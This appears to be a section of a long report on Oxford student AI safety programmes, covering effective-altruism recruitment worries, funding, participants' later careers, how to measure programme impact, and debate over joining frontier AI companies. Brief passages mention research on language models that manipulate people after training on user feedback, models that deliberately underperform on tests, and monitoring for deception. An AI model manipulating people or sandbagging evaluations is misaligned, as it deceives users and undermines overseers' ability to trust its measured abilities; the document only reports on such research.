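The feature's best argument is that people always have a reason to recruit more if they believe that bringing others into a movement does as much good as working on the problems themselves. A former participant complained that EA had become too preoccupied with increasing its membership. Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford’s ‘effective altruism’ dream* makes a similar point by comparing an early EA presentation to multi-level marketing. In the presentation, one person does good by persuading ten Oxford students to become donors.

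The writer's own story doesn't support a strong claim of indoctrination, though. The students at Leaf were unimpressed by Bankman-Fried's plan to get rich and give the money away. The writer didn't think they had all accepted the case for putting extinction first, and worried that too many had come for the essay prizes and free trips. The money seems to have done more to increase attendance than to change minds. The writer did become a vegetarian and still wants a career that helps others, and describes both as good results.

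Leaf's director, Jamie Harris, told Cherwell that former participants were raising money for effective charities and studying how to improve government decisions. Cherwell also asked EA Oxford, the local effective altruism group, for comment, but the article doesn't include one.

None of this is direct evidence about the AI safety groups. Leaf was for sixth-formers and covered farm animals and engineered diseases as well as AI, and the feature mentions neither OAISI nor its predecessors. The Clarion wrote about EA in general. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine in Philadelphia, describes students who went from EA-linked summer camps to university EA clubs and now care almost exclusively about AI risk. That is closer to the subject, but the students aren't from Oxford.

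The founders of the OxAI Safety Hub deliberately recruited outside EA, yet Open Philanthropy, the hub's main funder, classed its grant to them as part of "growing and empowering the EA community". This may only reflect which of the funder's teams had the budget. Open Philanthropy classed its grants to AI Safety Hub under risks from advanced AI, and its grants to OAISI under building capacity to deal with global catastrophes. Still, a student who joined the OxAI Safety Hub to avoid EA might have been surprised by the funder's description.

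EA also remained one way into the groups. James Lester, OAISI's president in 2025-26, became worried about AI through EA at Cambridge in 2022. Lester said so on OAISI's website and invited people from EA backgrounds to get in touch.

Oliver Habryka, who helped to run the Long-Term Future Fund, expressed the general worry better than the critics have when considering a $22,000 grant for meetups of people who read the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka noted that EA institutions would be paying the organisers to find talented people for the institutions' own priorities, while the members just wanted to learn interesting things and make friends. This could tempt organisers to be less than honest about their aims. Habryka didn't resolve the problem but recommended the grant, partly because it was small.

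A first-year who goes to an OAISI project evening for pizza and help with coding is in much the same position as those members. OAISI's main answer is that it is open with newcomers about its views and the objections to them. This openness addresses most of Habryka's concern about honesty, and OAISI could address more of it by telling people at their first event who pays for the office.

Openness doesn't stop funders and supervisors from subtly influencing which questions students work on. Funders who care most about catastrophe will naturally pay for more work on it. Anyone can check Subramani and colleagues' proofs about reward functions, and their correctness doesn't depend on who paid for Labs. But with different funders and supervisors, a student who spent that summer on deceptive language models might have studied biased hiring software instead.

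Students can come to share OAISI's worries without getting them from EA. At the 2025 course, they could have heard about deceptive AI from a university lecturer and then from Bengio, without going to a summer camp or a free dinner. The course wasn't completely separate from EA, since AIGI, where Barez works, also has money from Open Philanthropy. But students could ask questions in an ordinary lecture room, and nobody there needed them to join anything.

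## Where did participants go, and did the programmes make the difference?

At least five of the 22 people in the 2023 Labs round did further work in AI safety, two of them at OpenAI. The organisers of LASR Labs and ARBOx also say their participants went on to good jobs. But neither programme seems to have published what happened to similar applicants it rejected, so it is unclear how many participants would have found such jobs anyway.

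### What the 2023 Labs participants did next

Employers' websites, personal pages and lists of publications give later work for these five.

| Participant | Labs team | Later work | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Jaffe | Deception | Tests of AI agents, almost certainly at OpenAI | AI company |
| Marcus Williams | Reward functions | MATS, then monitoring models for deception at OpenAI | AI company |
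| Felix Hofstätter | Deception | Testing models at Apollo Research | Independent safety organisation |
| Rohan Subramani | Reward functions | Founded a research group, began a doctorate, then became a grantmaker | Nonprofit, university, funder |
| Louis Thomson | Deception | Finished a master's at Oxford and sat on OAISI's committee | University, student group |

Jaffe probably joined OpenAI within months of the programme. In April 2024 *Apply to LASR Labs* reported that one person from the 2023 round was on OpenAI's dangerous-capabilities team, which tests whether models can do seriously harmful things. *Chan Jun Shern*, a colleague's personal website, lists Jaffe as a lead author of MLE-bench, which OpenAI published that year and which uses 75 past machine learning competitions to measure how good AI agents are at engineering. The bibliography *Oliver Jaffe* also lists a similar test of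 whether AI can replicate research papers, and a paper on models that deliberately do badly in tests.

Williams took longer to get there. According to MATS's *Marcus Williams*, Williams was doing independent alignment research before joining MATS in summer 2024. At MATS, Williams worked on language models that learn to manipulate people when developers train them on users' feedback, much as the medical chatbot learns to soothe its reviewers. Williams then went to OpenAI.

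Hofstätter appears in a job advertisement, Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, as one of 11 members of the team that tests models.

Subramani's career has been the most varied. Subramani founded and led Aether, a research group on the safety of AI agents, then started a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving, which supported the unpaid programme Subramani took part in as a student. Coefficient Giving's *Rohan Subramani* gives May 2026 as the job's starting date. Before taking the job, Subramani also started a PhD at the University of Toronto, and is now on leave from it, according to Foresight Institute's *Rohan Subramani*.

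These five are probably not typical of the 22. None of them left AI safety, but that mostly reflects which people are easy to find. Safety organisations and funders name their staff online, while someone who went to work for a bank has little reason to mention a summer project from 2023.

In April 2024 the organisers counted three former participants at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute. They said several more were doing safety research in PhD programmes or still working with their supervisors. They named none of these people and didn't give a number for "several". If the three at the institute are not among the five in the table, at least eight of the 22, or 36%, have done further work in the field. The true share is probably higher, since the "several" must include some people outside the table.

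### What the organisers did next

Running a student group has also led to jobs, although some organisers had the jobs first or at the same time. OAISI's co-founder Nick Marsh took leave from an Oxford degree to work at the AI Futures Project. While president of OAISI, Rohan Selva-Radov worked on AI safety investments at Macroscopic Ventures, which OAISI describes as a nonprofit grantmaker. He had left Macroscopic by the following year. Joe Hardie helped to recruit for LASR Labs after it had moved to London.

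These careers differ from those of the Labs participants, and counting only research jobs would leave them out. Marsh worked on forecasting, Selva-Radov on investments and Hardie on running a programme. Someone who has organised a reading group for 40 people, found rooms and chosen between applicants has already done a small version of this work.

### How good are the programmes' own figures?

In its call for the round starting in January 2027, LASR Labs reports that 90% of its former participants went on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, the European Union's AI Act office and Coefficient Giving. The corresponding passage in an earlier call, *LASR Labs Summer 2025 applications are open*, listed fewer employers and gave no percentage.

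LASR's 90% figure is hard to interpret because LASR doesn't give the number of people behind it. It may cover everyone who has taken part or only those who answered a survey. In a hypothetical example, if 60 of 100 former participants replied and 54 of them worked in AI safety, the survey would give a rate of 90%. If only 20 of the 40 who didn't reply worked in the field, the true rate would be 74%. People who have left the field are probably less likely to reply, so a survey would tend to overstate the rate.

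It is also unclear how long someone has to stay in the field to be counted. "Gone on to work in" could include a six-month contract that ended two years ago. If LASR counts PhD students and people still working with their supervisors, some of the 90% have not yet had to compete for a job.

LASR recruits from anywhere, so the 90% figure also doesn't measure outcomes for Oxford students specifically. It may include the 2023 Labs round, because the listed employers include the OpenAI team that a 2023 participant had joined. Even if it does, it isn't a success rate for Oxford's student programmes.

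OAISI reports that participants from the first three rounds of ARBOx have become researchers or engineers at organisations like Anthropic, EleutherAI and Redwood Research, and that others have joined MATS or LASR or started PhDs. There is no figure for the share of participants who did so, and three people could account for the three named employers. It would help to know how many participants had a job in the field a year later. Places at MATS and LASR also need to be counted separately, because these are further training programmes and some people who attend them never get a job in AI safety.

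A low placement rate wouldn't always be bad. Someone who spends two weeks at ARBOx, finds that they dislike the work and goes back to chemistry counts as a failure in the placement rate, but they have saved themselves a year and perhaps saved an employer a poor hire.

### Would they have got there anyway?

Programmes choose people who already look likely to succeed. LASR advertises to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, then picks the strongest applicants. Many of them would do well without the programme. This selection bias can make a programme look very effective even if it makes no difference.

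When Arjun Khandelwal was on OAISI's committee as a first-year undergraduate, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had already hired Khandelwal as a contractor. According to OAISI, the work was on tests of how well AI can do AI research. If Khandelwal now took a permanent job at METR, OAISI could truthfully list METR among the places its members had gone, although the connection to METR came first.

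Some of the Labs participants had a similar head start. Hofstätter already had a grant for six months' research around the end of 2022. According to Aether (2025), Subramani helped run an effective altruism group and an alignment group as an undergraduate at Columbia University, and has done safety research at LASR, a centre in Berkeley, MATS and in independent groups. Each of these could count Subramani as a success, so adding up their totals would count one career several times.

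The 2023 Labs round was also unpaid, so it attracted people who wanted to do this research enough to give up a summer's wages. In a survey by MATS, 30% of former participants said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this motivated are the most likely to enter the field even without a programme.

Beginners are more promising if the aim is to change what people do. The two newcomers who went from the OxAI Safety Hub's events to Redwood's course probably wouldn't have got there that summer without the hub. A student group that introduces 65 people to the subject might have a much lower placement rate than LASR but still change more careers per pound.

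### Comparing people on either side of the line

A programme can estimate its effect from records it already has. Suppose that ARBOx scores all its applicants and has 20 who only just got in and 20 who only just missed. The two groups should be fairly similar, since a different interviewer or a bad morning could have put many of them on the other side of the line. Eighteen months after the decision, OAISI looks up what all 40 are doing. In this invented example, 12 of the 20 who got in have jobs in AI safety, and so do 8 of the 20 who didn't. Then

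effect at the margin = 12/20 − 8/20 = 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points

Twelve of these 20 participants found jobs in AI safety, and OAISI could truthfully advertise that 60% figure. But about eight of the 12 would probably have found such jobs anyway, so the programme made the difference for about four people.

This works only if scores near the cutoff are partly luck, and there is some evidence that they are. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers, then rated them again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. Of the two people who did best, one was first rated slightly above average and the other below average. If an expert's ratings are that uncertain, a half-point gap between two applications means very little.

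The people who got in will still be slightly stronger on average. A method called regression discontinuity corrects for this by using everyone's scores. The researcher fits one line showing how success rises with score among the people who got in, and another among those who didn't. If the programme has an effect, the two lines should be separated by a jump at the cut-off. In the example, the jump might be 15 points, with the other 5 coming from the difference in ability.

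Small numbers are a bigger problem. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20) ≈ 0.155

so the 95% range is about 20 ± 30 points. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 50. To get the margin of error down to 10 points, OAISI would need about 185 people in each group. If each round had five people close enough to the line on either side, that would take 37 rounds. Several programmes would have to combine their data, and the answer would then be about bootcamps in general.

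Some applicants rejected from ARBOx will go to ARENA instead and learn the same things, which shrinks the gap between accepted and rejected applicants. Comparing the two groups would then understate how much people learn at ARBOx, but it would still be the right measure of what would be lost if ARBOx closed, because people could go to ARENA in that case too.

The method applies only to people near the admissions cut-off, as its critics point out. An organiser at another bootcamp expected the best three people in a group of 15 to matter more than the other 12 combined, and none of those three would be near the cut-off. But the best three are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. The comparison is more useful for deciding whether to admit 25 people instead of 20 than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

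A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. OAISI has many more qualified applicants than places, so it could admit the obvious choices and draw lots among the next 20. This is hardly less fair than ranking applicants on differences that are mostly noise, though some people would find it unfair. OAISI would have to tell applicants about the lottery in advance and ask permission to follow their careers.

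### What the programmes have measured so far

In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety audited 17 of the field's training and research programmes, including LASR, ARENA and MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had chosen its measure of success before a round began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit didn't cover ARBOx or FIG, but OAISI's six-month follow-up would also lack a comparison group if it includes only people who took part.

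MATS did better than most because it published its response rate, which was 46%. Of those who replied, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those are very different answers, and it would be useful to know how many people gave each. Participants also can't know what would have happened without the programme, so even honest answers are guesses.

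A MATS organiser defended its record by arguing that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and that this is valuable if very powerful AI is only a few years away. The organiser also argued that randomising admissions would drive away mentors, who volunteer their time and want to pick the best people.

The point about speed is a good one, and the near-miss comparison can test it. If 60% of participants and 40% of near-misses have jobs after 18 months, but both groups are at 65% after four years, the programme has mainly saved people time. The point about mentors is a fair objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to people MATS has already turned down.

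Another programme, ML4Good, published its own impact assessment after reading the audit and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next round. A small organisation such as OAISI could also create a comparison group, using a spreadsheet of old scores, the applicants' consent and a few afternoons of work.

### Does a new researcher fill an empty post?

Suppose ARBOx turns someone into a strong candidate, and Redwood Research hires them. If Redwood would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, ARBOx has changed who got the job but not how much safety research gets done. The near-miss comparison can't detect this, and it could overstate ARBOx's effect if the person who would otherwise have been hired was one of the near-misses.

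How often this happens depends on how many good candidates there are. Weronika Żurek estimated in spring 2026 that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research programmes that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers can therefore choose from many bright, recently trained people, so one more from Oxford probably makes little difference.

Employers nonetheless complain that they can't find the people they want. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and its EA Forum post describes "hyper-selective hiring" that keeps promising candidates out. Employers want people who can work alone from the start because there are too few experienced researchers to supervise juniors. AI is taking over the easier tasks, which further raises the standard for new hires.

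A programme that makes someone good enough to hire adds a researcher if the post would otherwise stay empty. If employers already have five good candidates for each post, the programme mostly changes which of them gets hired. A two-week course probably does more to change who gets hired than to add researchers, because ten days is too short to become an independent researcher. Three months in a LASR team could do more to add researchers.

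Żurek thought the worst shortages were of senior researchers, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who can build up the field. She noted that student organisers were well placed for some of this work, but most wanted to be researchers. This makes the careers of Oxford's organisers look more valuable than they would if judged only by research jobs. The shortages also make it a pity that OAISI dropped its 2026 course for generalists, which would have trained people for some of the scarcer roles.

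### Is a job at a frontier AI company a success?

OAISI lists Anthropic among its participants' employers, and LASR lists OpenAI. Both regard these as good outcomes, but some people in AI safety think they are bad, because these companies are building the systems that the programmes aim to make safe.

In August 2025 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, commented on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that "recruiting for Anthropic is bad". Elmore wouldn't be surprised if the return on some training programmes was negative. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, cited figures showing that about 80% of former MATS participants were working on AI safety and 10% on capabilities (making AI more powerful). Dickens thought 10% was too high.

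On those figures, the programme would do harm overall only if one capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher did good. That is a lot, and some of the 10% would presumably have worked on capabilities anyway. But Elmore's objection also applies to safety researchers, since one who works at Anthropic helps it release its next model. If that counts against them, the 80% would also have to be divided by employer.

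The argument became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that this time, important staff still at the company publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. So the people who leave and the people who stay disagree about where a worried person can do most good, but not necessarily about the danger.

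On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who had given a guest lecture on Oxford's AI safety course a year earlier, appealed to people who put safety first to leave the companies building frontier AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with a company's main aim of releasing the next model. He also distrusted the arguments for staying because he had played down the risks of AI for years, and now thought this had been a way to keep doing work he enjoyed.

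Bengio has a stake in the matter because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. But LawZero also makes the appeal more practical. The governments of Canada and Germany have promised it more than $200 million, so it can offer at least some of these people another job.

The case for staying is reasonable, and Bengio accepts part of it. People inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders, can examine a model before its release, and can sometimes change what the company does. *What should you do next?*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of OpenAI employees who complained about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in return. OpenAI could have ignored them more easily if they had all left.

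People can also use what they learn at an AI company in later jobs elsewhere. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, where Marsh later worked. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR to help assess the companies from outside. Their earlier jobs probably made all three better at their later ones, which makes it harder to call the earlier jobs a mistake.

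Benton said former colleagues believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, but that they may take part in something terrible if they stay. Benton thought competition pushed every company to spend too little on safety, and that the public would not support restraint while it couldn't see what was happening inside the companies.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* answers that "it's complicated", because such a job is the best thing some people could do, while some of the jobs may be extremely harmful. It advises people to look closely at both the role and the company, and to be willing to leave. It also warns that working there may make it harder to think objectively about the risks, as Bengio found in academic research. This weakens the advice a little, since those who most need to leave may not see that they should.

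The two Labs participants who went to OpenAI show why the role matters. Williams's job is to catch models that deceive people or scheme, and it is hard to see how the world would be safer if nobody at OpenAI did that. The benefit of Jaffe's tests, which measure how well AI does machine learning, is less clear. Governments can use them to see when AI is starting to speed up its own development, but every company can also use them as a score to improve. Having the tests still seems better on balance, but a programme that counts both jobs simply as "AI safety" hides this difference.

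Bengio's appeal applies much more strongly to experienced staff than to new graduates. OpenAI could probably replace a junior researcher within weeks from the thousands who finish training programmes each year, so one graduate turning down a job will hardly slow the company. Senior researchers are much harder to replace, and they are the people LawZero and METR need. Few organisations outside the companies have enough senior people to train someone leaving ARBOx or LASR, so these graduates may reasonably start at a company, but they should decide beforehand what would make them leave.
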